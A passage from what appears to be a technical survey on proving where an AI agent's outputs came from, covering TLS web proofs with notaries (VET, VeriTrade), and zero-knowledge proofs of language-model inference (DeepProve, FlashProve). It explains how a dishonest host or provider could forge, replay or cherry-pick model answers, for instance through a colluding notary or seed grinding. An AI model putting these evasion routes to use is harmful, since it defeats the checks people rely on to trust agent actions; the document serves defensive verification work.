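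Podda and colleagues want regulators to require the proofs, because a wallet reveals more than the facts a person chooses to share. Each credential comes with a signature and other unique values that a service needs in order to check it. Two services that compare these values can tell that they dealt with the same person. Desmarais reports in *Europe's Digital Wallets May Be More Traceable Than Intended* that cryptographers are still warning about this risk as the deadline approaches. A database would create the same kind of identifier if it signed one commitment for an agent to reuse. It can avoid this by signing a new commitment, made with a new r, for each request.

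## Proving that data came from a named web service

A company's own database can sign the values it gives to agents, but an outside web service usually won't. An agent that gets a price or an answer from such a service needs another way to show where the data came from. In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) describe VET (Verifiable Execution Traces), a framework for doing this. They also built VeriTrade, a trading agent that attaches evidence to each trade.

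VET guards against the agent's host, the party that operates the machine running the agent's software. VeriTrade gets its decisions from Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model that Anthropic serves over the web, so the host runs only light code that assembles prompts and passes on answers. The host can still invent a decision, change a price before the model sees it, or call a cheaper model. Grigor and colleagues cite developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

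### Why a saved response convinces nobody else

Web services encrypt their traffic with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the "s" in "https". When a connection opens, the server presents a certificate and signs part of the handshake, the opening exchange of messages. This shows the client that it has reached, say, api.anthropic.com. The two sides then derive shared secret keys. From then on, the sender encrypts each message and adds an authentication tag, a short code that only someone with the keys can compute.

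The tag convinces only the client, which knows that it didn't write the message itself and that only the server has the same keys. A dishonest host could complete a genuine handshake with Anthropic, replace the reply "hold" with "buy", and encrypt and tag the new reply correctly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that TLS has no signature on the data itself that would expose the change. In *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026), TLSNotary, the Ethereum Foundation project whose software VET uses, compares a record of such a session to a screenshot of a bank balance.

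A zero-knowledge proof can't show that data came from a web service if the client makes the proof alone. In *Binding Agent ID* (2025), a proposal for identifying agents, the client records a session and then proves that the handshake was valid and that the server's response contained certain data. But the client's secret input includes the session keys, so the client can forge a response that still satisfies every equation in the proof. According to TLSNotary, a second party has to take part during the session, and no cryptography applied afterward can substitute for this.

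### Splitting the keys with a notary

In a web proof, the prover shares the client's side of the connection with a second party, the notary, so that neither holds the full keys. The powers of 2 modulo 23 from the Schnorr example show how this is possible.

Suppose all arithmetic is modulo 23 and the server's secret exponent is 7, so its public value is 2^7 = 13. The prover picks the exponent 3 and the notary picks 5, so their public values are 2^3 = 8 and 2^5 = 9. The prover sends the server the product, 8 × 9 = 3, which looks like any other client's value. The server computes the shared secret as 3^7 = 2. The prover can compute only 13^3 = 12, and the notary only 13^5 = 4. The shared secret is the product of these two values, 12 × 4 = 2, so neither party can work it out alone.

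Real connections use elliptic curves and far larger numbers, and the two parties combine their parts using secure two-party computation, which lets them calculate a result without revealing their inputs to each other. *DECO* (2019), an early design of this kind, let a prover show where data came from without special hardware or any change to the server.

A session with TLSNotary then runs as follows:

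1. The prover and notary jointly operate the connection. Only the prover sees the request and the response in readable form.
2. The prover commits to both. It can't commit to a forged response, because it doesn't have the full keys.
3. The notary signs the commitments, including one to the server's identity. It learns neither the text nor which server the prover contacted.
4. The prover later opens the parts it wants to disclose. The verifier checks them against the notary's signature and the server's certificate.

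A verifier who is online during the session can take the notary's place and doesn't need to trust anyone else. An auditor who looks at the trade a week later must rely on the notary's signature.

### Where zero-knowledge proofs come in

TLSNotary, one of the protocols that developers often call zkTLS, uses zero-knowledge proofs to ensure that whatever the prover discloses matches what it committed to during the session. These proofs can't show an outsider that the session took place, although the name zkTLS suggests that they cover everything.

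Redaction may be enough to hide part of an exchange. The prover opens some commitments and leaves the others closed, so the verifier learns only what the open ones contain. To show that a hidden part satisfies a condition, the prover also needs a zero-knowledge proof. EthSystems' *zk-TLS* gives the example of an investor who must hold a minimum balance at a brokerage before buying a bond. The investor runs a notarised session with the brokerage's website and proves that the balance in the response is above the minimum, without revealing the balance itself. This is the same kind of statement as the trading agent's cap check, except that the number comes from a named outside source.

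VET mostly relies on redaction. The main secret is the host's API key, the password that Anthropic's service requires with every request, and the host can redact it. Grigor and colleagues call this guarantee minimal disclosure, meaning that the verifier can't learn a designated secret from the proof. It is weaker than zero-knowledge.

Redaction works less well for a proprietary prompt. A language model will write almost anything on instruction, so a verifier who sees only the answer "buy" can't rule out that a hidden prompt told the model to say it. VET's verifier has to check that the request follows the agent's declared template, but it can't do this when the prompt is redacted. A zero-knowledge proof about the hidden prompt could solve this. Grigor and colleagues mention proofs that would hide whole segments of a run, but don't develop them.

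TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (April 2026) announces a faster method in which zero-knowledge proofs have a larger role. The prover holds the full keys, while the verifier forwards the encrypted traffic and keeps a copy, so the prover can't replace a response once the verifier has recorded it. The prover then proves in zero knowledge that the keys it uses to decrypt the recording came from the connection's handshake. Without this proof, the prover could search for a false key that decrypts a few of the recorded bytes to the number it wants.

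Proxy mode relies on a secure connection between the verifier and the server. An attacker who redirected that connection and worked with the prover could insert false responses using the prover's keys. The server also sees the verifier's network address instead of the prover's, and may block that address if it belongs to a data center. TLSNotary recommends the split-key method for financial proofs and other high-stakes uses.

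### The Agent Identity Document

A web proof covers one interaction with one service, but a trade depends on several services. VeriTrade fetches prices from CoinGecko and prediction-market data from Polymarket, sends them to Claude, and places the resulting order on the exchange CoW Swap. To check a trade, a verifier has to know which services the agent is supposed to use and what evidence to expect from each.

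VET puts this information in an *Agent Identity Document* (AID). For each component, the AID describes the service and specifies how to verify it. The entry for VeriTrade's model contains the version name, claude-haiku-4-5-20251001, the address of Anthropic's service, the version of TLSNotary and the notary's public key. For components that use web proofs, the AID also identifies two small algorithms by their hashes. One turns the agent's text into a web request, and the other extracts text from the response.

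The agent's ID is a hash of the whole document, so a host can't switch to another model or notary without changing the ID. The downside is that the ID also changes when a provider retires a model version or a notary replaces its key.

VeriTrade uses web proofs only for Claude. The market data goes through an *enclave proxy*, a program in an enclave that contacts the service, reads the exchange and signs a record of it. The proxy is faster, and the prices are public anyway. In outline, a verifier checks a trade like this:

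- It checks the proxy's signature on the market data.
- It rebuilds the prompt from that data and compares it with the request that the notary signed for. This catches a host that fetched the real price but gave the model a different one.
- It checks the notary's signature on the exchange with Anthropic.
- It extracts the decision from the response and compares it with the trade.

The host's own code needs no proof because it has only a few deterministic steps, which the verifier repeats. An agent that does more computation on the host would need a proof of the whole run, which could include web proofs of its calls to outside services.

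### The composition theorem

Grigor and colleagues prove that these separate checks add up to a check of the whole agent. Each component's proof is sound against some set of attackers. For the web proof, that set includes a malicious host but not a host that controls the notary. If Adv_model and Adv_tool stand for the sets of attackers that the proofs for the model and for each tool can withstand, the combined scheme withstands

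Adv_agent = Adv_model ∩ Adv_tool1 ∩ Adv_tool2 ∩ …

where ∩ means the attackers that belong to every set.

Suppose the verifier accepts a decision that the agent never made. The verifier has checked that the recorded steps fit together, so at least one step must be false, and its proof must be forged. But each component's proof is sound against this attacker, so a forgery has only a negligible chance of success. More steps give the attacker more chances, but the total chance is at most the sum of the chances for each proof. With 100 proofs and a chance of 2^(−128) for each, the total stays below 2^(−121).

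The intersection means that the whole agent is only as secure as its weakest component:

| Part of VeriTrade | Evidence | Who could defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions from Claude Haiku 4.5 | web proof | the notary together with the host, or Anthropic |
| Prices from CoinGecko | enclave proxy | anyone who breaks the Intel enclave, or CoinGecko |
| Market sentiment from Polymarket | enclave proxy | anyone who breaks the Intel enclave, or Polymarket |

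A host that extracted the enclave's key could, without attacking the notary, sign false data showing a price crash, send it to the real model, and get a genuine decision to sell. Giving the agent another tool can't make it harder to deceive, and usually adds another party to trust.

The tiny probabilities above apply only to attackers within the intersection. A dishonest notary can forge a session every time it tries.

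### How much time the proofs add

Grigor and colleagues timed calls to five models, using 500-byte requests and 1 KB responses. The table gives average times in seconds.

| Model | Direct call | Enclave proxy | Web proof, 1st message | Web proof, 32nd message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
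| Ministral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 |

The overhead depends on the length of the exchange and hardly at all on the size of the model, because the notary helps encrypt the text but doesn't help run the model. Later messages take longer because an agent normally resends the entire conversation with each request. If every round adds 1.5 KB, the 32nd request contains about 47 KB.

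With a single long-lived connection, the two parties have to prepare for its full capacity in advance. Preparing for six messages took about 9.8 seconds, and the notary could not handle more. VET instead opens a new connection for each message and prepares the next, larger one while the model is still answering. This cut the initial wait to about 1.5 seconds and allowed 32 messages.

Grigor and colleagues report that a notarized call typically takes less than three times as long as a direct one. Claude Haiku 4.5 was within that range on average. Its 32 notarized messages took 136.1 seconds, or about 4.3 seconds each, which is 2.4 times the direct time. But the overhead grew with the conversation, and by the 32nd message only Claude Sonnet 4.5 was still under three times the direct time, while Ministral 3B had reached almost eight. These ratios slightly overstate the overhead of web proofs,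 because the direct times come from a single short message and leave out any slowdown that a long conversation would cause anyway. An agent can limit the growth by summarizing older messages, but if a model writes the summary, it also has to be authenticated.

The network was also unusually good, with the agent about 5 milliseconds from its notary over a link of roughly 5 gigabits per second. TLSNotary expected an upgrade planned for 2025 to require about 25 MB of upload per session, plus 10 MB for every kilobyte sent and 40 KB for every kilobyte received. By that formula, a 47 KB request needs almost 500 MB. VET's link could carry this in under a second, but a home connection with an upload speed of 20 megabits per second would take more than three minutes. Benchmarks in TLSNotary's *alpha.14 Performance Improvements* (2026) show a smaller effect, with the same run taking 4.0 seconds on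 fiber and 14.9 seconds on cable.

VeriTrade took an average of 5.80 seconds per decision with web proofs and 4.20 seconds with an enclave proxy, over 20 runs each. An agent that trades periodically can tolerate the extra 1.6 seconds. Grigor and colleagues accepted the delay because an enclave proxy would have handled the API key and the prompts in readable form, so anyone who broke into the enclave could have stolen them.

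Peer, a service for exchanging ordinary money for cryptocurrency, moved its payment checks from a web-proof system to an enclave in 2026, cutting the time from about thirty seconds to under one. TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026) objects that users' login tokens now enter Peer's enclave, whereas before they went only to the server the user was logging into. TLSNotary acknowledges its own interest in the matter and reports that its proxy mode takes under two seconds.

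The Peer case complicates VET's claim that trusting a notary is a strictly weaker assumption than trusting an enclave. The claim holds for privacy, since the notary never sees the text. But for preventing forgery, TLSNotary considers Peer's move to an enclave an improvement. Before the move, Peer alone held the signing key and could have approved a payment that never happened. Now a forger would also have to get past Amazon's enclave protections.

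TLSNotary's *Introduction* lists support only for TLS 1.2, the older of the two versions in common use. PSE, the Ethereum Foundation lab that develops the software, had paused work on TLS 1.3 support as of May 2026. If a service stopped accepting TLS 1.2, an agent could no longer use TLSNotary with it. The project released its first beta on November 14, 2026, and describes it as a step toward general availability.

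### The service that answered and the model it ran

A web proof identifies a server by its certificate. VeriTrade's evidence shows that Anthropic's server returned a certain response. The response may name a model, but the evidence doesn't show that this model produced it. The proof would still verify if the provider had run a compressed version of the model or a different one. Grigor and colleagues assume that every service in the AID behaves as specified and exclude faulty or colluding services from their analysis. To show which weights produced an answer, the provider would have to supply a proof of the model's computation or run the model in an enclave.

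The GPT-4o figures came from calls made through a gateway called RedPill. A web proof of those calls would show that RedPill answered, but not that it had passed the request on to OpenAI.

Many agents reach models through such intermediaries, and *TrustedARI* (2026) finds that existing notary protocols suit this setup poorly. Most would force the intermediary to read the agent's text to build the request. Avoiding this would require proving statements about the entire encrypted exchange, which would take too many resources to be practical.

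The content can also be wrong, like the mistyped payroll figure. If CoinGecko published a bad price, VeriTrade would trade on it and attach correct evidence of where it came from. A genuine web page may also display something the prover typed, such as the income field of a user profile, so the verifier has to know which site the data came from and who can write to that field.

### When the notary colludes

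If the prover and notary collude, they have the complete keys between them and can forge a session as easily as a client could without a notary. *Collusion-Resistant TLS Attestation Protocols* (Şen, 2026) points out that nobody can tell the forged session from a real one. Anyone who steals the notary's signing key can also forge proofs.

The AID contains the notary's public key but no evidence of who controls the private key. Anyone can run the notary software, and Grigor and colleagues ran two of their three test notaries themselves. A host that secretly ran its own notary in production could forge every decision. TLSNotary's documentation says the protocol has no trust assumptions, but this is true only for a verifier who takes part in the session.

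Grigor and colleagues suggest three ways to make the notary more trustworthy. An independent organization can run it, several organizations can split its role, or it can run inside an enclave. They tested the enclave, which raised the time for 32 messages from 136.1 to 152.0 seconds, about 12%. Someone who breaks the enclave can forge sessions but doesn't obtain the API key, because the notary still can't read the exchange.

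Splitting the notary's role so that no single machine can sign is harder and, according to TLSNotary, was not yet practical in June 2026. The project suggests instead that a verifier require signatures from several independent notaries and accept a result only if enough of them agree. A cheating prover would then have to corrupt enough notaries to meet that threshold.

Separate signatures work for a bank balance, which stays the same from one session to the next. They work poorly for VeriTrade's model calls because each notary has to witness its own session, and a language model may answer "buy" in one and "hold" in the next. Honest notaries could therefore disagree. Each extra session also takes the prover as much work as the first.

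*Collusion-Minimized TLS Attestation Protocol for Decentralized Applications* (Şen, Osmanoğlu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that needs only one session, which the prover runs with one main verifier while a group of auxiliary verifiers checks the work. The auxiliary verifiers jointly generate random values for the session, which ties each verifier to it. Only a participant could check some parts of the protocol, so the design replaces them with parts that others can check. If enough of the auxiliary verifiers approve, they produce a joint signature.

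The prover's work stays the same however many auxiliary verifiers there are, whereas repeating the session would multiply it. Şen and colleagues prove that the scheme resists forgery under standard cryptographic assumptions, and their prototype added only modest overhead even with large groups. A prover could still cheat by corrupting enough of the group. They designed the scheme for blockchain applications, but using a single session would also avoid VeriTrade's problem of conflicting answers.

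### Old answers and chosen answers

VET doesn't guarantee that a proof is recent, so a host could also mislead a verifier with a genuine proof, for example by presenting last week's decision to buy as today's. Grigor and colleagues propose adding cryptographic timestamps or values from a randomness beacon, a public service that publishes a new random number at regular intervals. If a request contains the number published at noon, the host can't have prepared it before then. A timestamp on the finished proof sets the latest time the exchange could have happened.

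*Verification of Lightning Network Channel Balances with Trusted Execution Environments (TEE)* (2025) similarly relies on a notarised time. An enclave signs a report of a payment node's balance, but the node's operator could save a report from a day when the balance was high and present it later. A web proof of the report's delivery establishes when the node sent it.

Freshness doesn't stop a host from choosing among several answers. Language models can give different responses to the same prompt. Suppose Claude would recommend a certain purchase one time in ten. A host that wants to make the purchase and asks twenty times has an 88% chance of getting at least one recommendation (1 − 0.9^20). Twenty requests at 5.80 seconds each take less than two minutes. The host can then publish the answer it wants, with a valid web proof, and delete the others.

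Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that VET can't prevent this. VET authenticates outputs, but it doesn't provide what they call host-independent autonomy, in which the host can't influence the agent by suppressing or delaying its outputs. They leave that to future work. A beacon would not be enough, because all twenty requests could contain the same random number. Someone other than the host would have to count the runs. For example, a notary could number each agent's sessions and include the number in its signature, so that a verifier who received decision 20 could ask for the nineteen before it.

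## Proving that a given language model produced a text

VeriTrade's web proofs show which server returned an answer, but not which model computed it. The provider can prove which model it was with a proof of inference. Inference means running a trained model on an input, and the proof shows that a particular set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training, produced the text.

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for proving that a given language model produced an entire reply. The proof covers every token (a word or part of a word) the model generates. The company Lagrange Labs built the system with researchers at several universities.

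### The exact statement

Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, write the public statement of such a proof as (A, x, y, Com(W)):

- A is the model's architecture, meaning the number and size of its layers and the operations in each.
- x is the input text.
- y is the output text.
- Com(W) is a commitment to the weights W.

The witness consists of the weights and any values needed to open the commitment. The verifier accepts if there are weights that match the commitment and make the architecture A produce y from x.

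The statement doesn't name the model, so a verifier who wants to know that a text came from Google's Gemma 3 has to learn from someone else which commitment belongs to Gemma 3. The statement also doesn't show how much of the declared architecture the secret weights use, or whether the text y is true. Globes' *Former SSI engineer founds AI startup in Tel Aviv* reported in February 2026 that the industry expected Attestable, a startup working on such proofs, to keep agents from misusing incorrect data from other agents. A proof of inference can reveal that data didn't come from the named model, but it can't detect the model's own mistakes.

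In outline, a language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the lists by weight matrices and applies a few other functions. The last layer gives a score to every token that could come next. Most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, so a proof system needs an efficient way to check it.

### Checking a matrix product with random numbers

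In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check the product of two n × n matrices with about 3n² multiplications. Multiplying the matrices again by the ordinary method takes n³.

Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The prover claims that the product AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks a random list r, here (1, 2), and multiplies both sides of the claim by it. Multiplying a matrix by a list is quick, and the verifier never multiplies two matrices.

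| Step | Correct product | One wrong entry (23 instead of 22) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Br | (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23) | (17, 23) |
| A(Br) | (17 + 46, 51 + 92) = (63, 143) | (63, 143) |
| Claimed product times r | (19 + 44, 43 + 100) = (63, 143) | (19 + 46, 43 + 100) = (65, 143) |

In the last column, 65 differs from 63, which exposes the error. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the check takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion for the full product.

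A prover who knew r in advance could cheat by claiming that the first row of the product is (21, 21). This false row would pass because 21 + 42 is also 63. The prover must therefore fix its claim before it learns r. When the verifier draws r from the numbers modulo a large prime p, the errors in a false row cancel with probability only 1/p.

### The sum-check protocol

Freivalds' check still requires the verifier to have both matrices, and one of them usually contains secret weights. The sum-check protocol, from around 1990, avoids this requirement by reducing a claim about a long sum to a claim about a polynomial's value at one point.

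The first number in the table, 63, is the sum 1 × 17 + 2 × 23. The prover can describe each pair of factors by a straight line. The line a(k) = 1 + k passes through 1 at k = 0 and 2 at k = 1, and b(k) = 17 + 6k passes through 17 and 23. Their product is

g(k) = a(k)·b(k) = 17 + 23k + 6k²

and the claim becomes g(0) + g(1) = 63. The protocol then takes four steps:

1. The prover sends the polynomial g.
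2. The verifier checks the sum: g(0) is 17 and g(1) is 46, which add up to 63.
3. The verifier picks a random value of k, say 3, and computes g(3) = 17 + 69 + 54 = 140.
4. The verifier checks that a(3)·b(3) is also 140. It is, since a(3) = 4 and b(3) = 35.

Suppose a cheating prover claims that the sum is 65. It has to send a polynomial that passes step 2, such as 18 + 23k + 6k², whose values at 0 and 1 are 18 and 47. At k = 3 this polynomial gives 141, so step 4 fails. Any other false polynomial of degree 2 would also fail at all but at most two values of k.

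A sum of two terms needs one round. For a sum of 4,096 terms, the prover labels each term with a 12-digit binary number, treats each digit as a variable, and runs one round per digit. Each round halves the number of terms. A random combination of the rows lets one run cover the whole matrix product rather than a single entry.

At the end, the verifier needs one value of the polynomial that encodes the weights. The prover supplies it with a short proof that it comes from the committed weights, so the verifier never handles the weight matrix. The polynomials the prover sends along the way could still reveal something about the weights, so a zero-knowledge version masks them with random values.

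### Lookup tables for softmax and other non-linear steps

Sum-check works well for additions and multiplications, but a model also uses functions that have no simple form in those terms, such as softmax. Softmax turns scores into positive shares that add up to 1. For the scores 2, 1 and 0, it takes the exponentials 7.39, 2.72 and 1 and divides each by their sum, 11.11, which gives shares of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

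The division is easy to prove because the verifier can check a multiplication instead, in this case that 0.665 × 11.11 is 7.39, up to rounding. For the exponential, the prover uses a public table of inputs and outputs and proves that every pair in its computation appears there. This kind of proof is called a *lookup argument*.

DeepProve's lookup argument, called logup, compares two sums of fractions. Suppose each pair has been turned into one number, the table holds 3, 4 and 5, and the computation used 3, 5 and 3. The prover declares how often it used each entry: twice, never and once. For a random α, the verifier checks that

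1/(α − 3) + 1/(α − 5) + 1/(α − 3) = 2/(α − 3) + 0/(α − 4) + 1/(α − 5)

With α = 7, both sides equal 1. If the computation had used 6, which isn't in the table, instead of 5, the left side would be 1.5 and the right side would still be 1. The prover has to declare its counts before it learns α, or it could adjust them to make the sums match.

A table has a limited number of entries, so the model's numbers must be rounded to fit it. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) measured the resulting loss of accuracy for another prover. Each of its tables has 65,536 entries, so neighboring inputs to the exponential are about 0.00024 apart. The average error in the softmax outputs was 7.2 × 10⁻⁶. On the models tested, the tables changed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by less than 0.0001. Lookup tables account for very little of the difference between a provable model and an ordinary one, and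 rounding the weights and the matrix multiplications accounts for more.

### Linking the layers

Besides proving each layer's computation, the prover has to show that each layer's output is the next layer's input. Otherwise, it could cheat by giving the second layer an input that the first layer never produced. DeepProve's code prevents this with GKR, a protocol named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum that works backward from the output. Sum-check turns a claim about a layer's output into a claim about that layer's weights and input. Since the input is the previous layer's output, this step repeats until the last remaining claim is about the text the verifier already has.

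Working backward saves the prover a lot of computation. Many older methods commit separately to every intermediate step, and *GKR for LLM Inference Proving* identifies those commitments as a major bottleneck.

NanoZK makes a separate proof for each part of a layer and links the layers with commitments. The proof for layer 5 contains a commitment to its output, and the proof for layer 6 has to start from the same commitment. Several machines can then work on different layers at once. The proofs for a 12-layer model total about 83 KB. The design in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) instead combines proofs recursively, so the final proof is the same size whatever the model's size.

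These methods are also becoming more modular. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives each common operation its own reusable proof, and developers can combine these proofs for different architectures.

### Checking a finished text in one pass

A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on everything before it. A proof that followed this process step by step would take a great deal of computation. Gailly and colleagues note that the circuit would either grow with the square of the text's length or have to model the computer's memory.

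DeepProve certifies the finished sequence instead. If the input is "the order is" and the reply is "within the limit", the prover can run the model once over all six words and show that "within" had the top score after "is", "the" after "within", and "limit" after the second "the". This gives the same result as generating the words one by one, because in models of this type the scores at each position depend only on the words up to that point.

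To prove that a token has the top score, the prover has to show that no other token has a higher one. This means comparing hidden numbers, as in the check of an order against its cap, but across a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens or more.

### How long DeepProve takes

Gailly and colleagues tested DeepProve on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and Gemma 3, which Google released in 2025. Both are small by current standards. GPT-2's smallest version has 124 million parameters, and Gemma 3's has 270 million. The proofs take 1 to 3.7 seconds to verify. Splitting the proving work among several machines raises the proving rate to 1,855 tokens a minute.

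The *DeepProve* code repository lists lower rates for 512-token texts on a 24-core server with 504 GB of memory. The table shows the wait for a 1,000-token message (about 750 English words) at each rate, assuming the rate stays the same for longer texts.

| Run | Tokens proved per minute | Wait for 1,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, in the paper | 174 | 5.7 minutes |
| Gemma 3, in the paper | 86 | 11.6 minutes |
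| Several machines, in the paper | 1,855 | 32 seconds |
| GPT-2, 24-core server | 67 | 15 minutes |
| Gemma 3, 24-core server | 27 | 37 minutes |

Running a model without a proof is far faster, even when the model is much larger. NVIDIA reports over 1,000 tokens per second for each user from Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-parameter model, on eight Blackwell processors. At that speed, a 1,000-token message takes about a second. An agent in a live negotiation can wait that long, but probably not twelve minutes. The two times come from such different hardware that their ratio wouldn't measure how much the proof slows the model down.

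Gailly and colleagues say DeepProve is 20 to 60 times as fast as earlier systems, including zkGPT (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025). zkGPT proved a GPT-2 inference in under 25 seconds, 185 times as fast as ZKML, a 2024 system. But Gailly and colleagues say zkGPT was a partial implementation that handled a single token. At 25 seconds per token, proving a 1,000-token message would take almost seven hours.

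Two accounts of zkLLM (2024) conflict. Gong and colleagues cite it as an end-to-end system that proved a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof of about 200 KB. Gailly and colleagues say it focused on particular components, such as softmax. Its 13-billion-parameter result is therefore hard to compare with DeepProve's results on smaller models, where the proofs cover the whole reply.

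### A proof for a 400-billion-parameter model

Zero-knowledge proofs are now feasible for large models, although *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described them as infeasible in February 2026. On November 2, Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. Anthropic and these researchers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which appears to be the largest model with a reported complete proof and timings.

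On one Nvidia H100 processor with 24 CPU cores, FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second, so a 1,024-token request takes around nine seconds of GPU time (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). Constantin reports that the previous system to prove Maverick needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens (*Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, 2026).

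Maverick is easier to prove than its size suggests. It is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token (about 17 billion of 400 billion). The prover also loads the weights one layer-sized piece at a time, so it can run on a single 80 GB processor with about 290 GB of ordinary memory.

Before the first proof, the provider commits to the model's weights, which takes about 39 minutes. One commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. A single processor would take more than four years to handle that many at nine seconds each.

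Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the same model with vLLM, a common program for serving language models. Ticong explains in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that this figure is relative to the time vLLM takes to process a prompt, and that the main benchmark checked only one generated token per request. Checking every token of a reply did not measurably change the proving speed. A model normally needs more GPU time to write a token than to read one, so the ratio for long replies is probably below 72.

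A receiving agent also has to check the proof, which takes 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads, or 21 seconds on one. Repeating the computation would need only about a tenth of a second of GPU time, but the agent would need the secret weights and enough processors to hold them. It can check the proof with an ordinary computer and a 6.5 MB commitment.

Attestable has published figures for the same type of processor, which noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* examines. The company calls them alpha results.

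| | FlashProve | Attestable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B |
| Parameters | 400 billion, 17 billion per token | 31 billion |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | about 16,000 tokens |
| Speed on one H100 | 110 tokens per second | 53 to 77 tokens per second |
| Proof size | 18.78 MB | 4.35 to 7.92 MiB |
| Time to check on a CPU | 17 seconds | 0.16 to 0.65 seconds |
| Code | public | not public |

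On these figures, Attestable handles longer texts and its proofs are faster to check. Nobody outside the company can confirm this, because it hasn't named the proof system or published the analysis behind its security claims. FlashProve's code comes with computer-checked proofs of its protocol's security. Those proofs cover a slow reference verifier, not the fast one meant for daily use, although Help Net Security reports that the two gave the same results on every test. This gap matters because errors in verifier code have let attackers forge proofs in other systems.

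The other 2026 figures come from ordinary CPUs. Wang measured NanoZK on one Intel Xeon, where a complete layer took 94 seconds at a width of 128 (the model used 128 numbers for each token). For GPT-2's width of 768, Wang gives only a projection that all 12 layers would take about 14 minutes with GPUs.

### The distance from models in service

Maverick came out in April 2025, and the leading companies have released several generations of models since. They keep the weights of their best models private, and none attaches proofs to its models' replies. Anthropic hasn't announced plans to use FlashProve in its commercial services, and FlashProve is labeled an unmaintained research artifact in its code repository.

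Text length is a more definite obstacle than model size. By the 32nd message, a request in the VET tests contained about 47 KB of text, or roughly 12,000 tokens. FlashProve's limit is 1,024 tokens. Attestable's prover could handle a request of that length, but its limit is one sixteenth of the 256,000 tokens that Gemma 4 31B accepts. An agent also makes many calls in one run, and each needs a proof unless a single proof covers them all.

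FlashProve works only with mixture-of-experts models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). The architecture has to be public, which a company might not want. Someone who measures how long a proof takes to generate might also learn something about the weights, a problem that Infobae says Anthropic left for later work.

### The provable model and the one usually served

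Models normally run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of significant digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A processor may add in a different order when it serves more users at once, so the same model can give slightly different scores for the same input.

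Most inference proofs use a *quantised* model, which rounds weights and intermediate values to integers, because integer arithmetic gives the same result in any order, as a proof requires. If each integer step represents 1/16, a weight of 0.37 becomes 6, which stands for 0.375. DeepProve uses 12-bit integers, which allow 4,096 different values. FlashProve's version of Maverick has 4-bit weights, which allow only 16 values, although such formats usually vary the step size between groups of weights. Attestable reports that it proves the non-linear operations in floating point and uses 8-bit integers only for the matrix multiplications.

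Rounding may change a model's text even when it barely affects the model's quality. If two versions of a model choose the same next token 99.5% of the time, the chance that they agree on every token of a 500-token reply is only 8% (0.995^500). Anthropic's researchers compared 192 replies from an ordinary floating-point run of Maverick with the top choices of the integer model. Ticong reports that none of the 192 matched at every position.

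A provider therefore can't serve replies in the usual way and attach proofs later. One option is to serve the integer model itself, so that customers get exactly the text the proof covers. Another is to accept tokens that the integer model ranked a little below its top choice. FlashProve supports this, but the proof is weaker. If a verifier accepted either of the top two tokens at every position, a 100-token reply could take up to 2^100 forms, and somebody with access to the scores could steer it toward the one they wanted. Ticong notes that a proof of this kind doesn't establish how the text was generated.

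### Random sampling and seeds

Many services sample tokens at random instead of always choosing the top-ranked one, so a token with a 10% probability appears about one time in ten. To prove that a model produced a sampled reply, the prover has to include the random choice in the computation. It can do this with a *seed*, a short number from which a fixed procedure generates all the random numbers for the reply. For example, if the procedure generates a number between 0 and 1, the rule might be to answer "buy" below 0.1 and "hold" otherwise. Anyone who repeats the procedure with the same seed gets the same answer.

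If the provider could choose the seed after seeing the request, it could try seeds until the model output "buy", which would take about ten attempts on average. The proof would be valid, because the model does give that answer for that seed. Gong and colleagues therefore assume that the provider commits to a public seed that fixes the model's random choices. The provider should also commit before it can know the request. One solution is for the provider to commit to a secret number in advance and for the customer to add a fresh number to the request. The seed is then a hash of both numbers.

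DeepProve and FlashProve avoid the issue by always taking the top-ranked token. This would also help with the host that asks for the same trading decision twenty times and publishes the answer it likes, because the same prompt would produce the same answer every time. The host could still try small changes to the prompt, but VET limits these by checking the prompt against the agent's declared template.

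### The complete input

The statement has to include everything the model read. Services usually put a *system prompt*, which contains instructions that the customer doesn't see, before the customer's message. If the proof allowed the system prompt to be any hidden text, it would show very little, because that text could determine the answer, as a redacted prompt can in a web proof.

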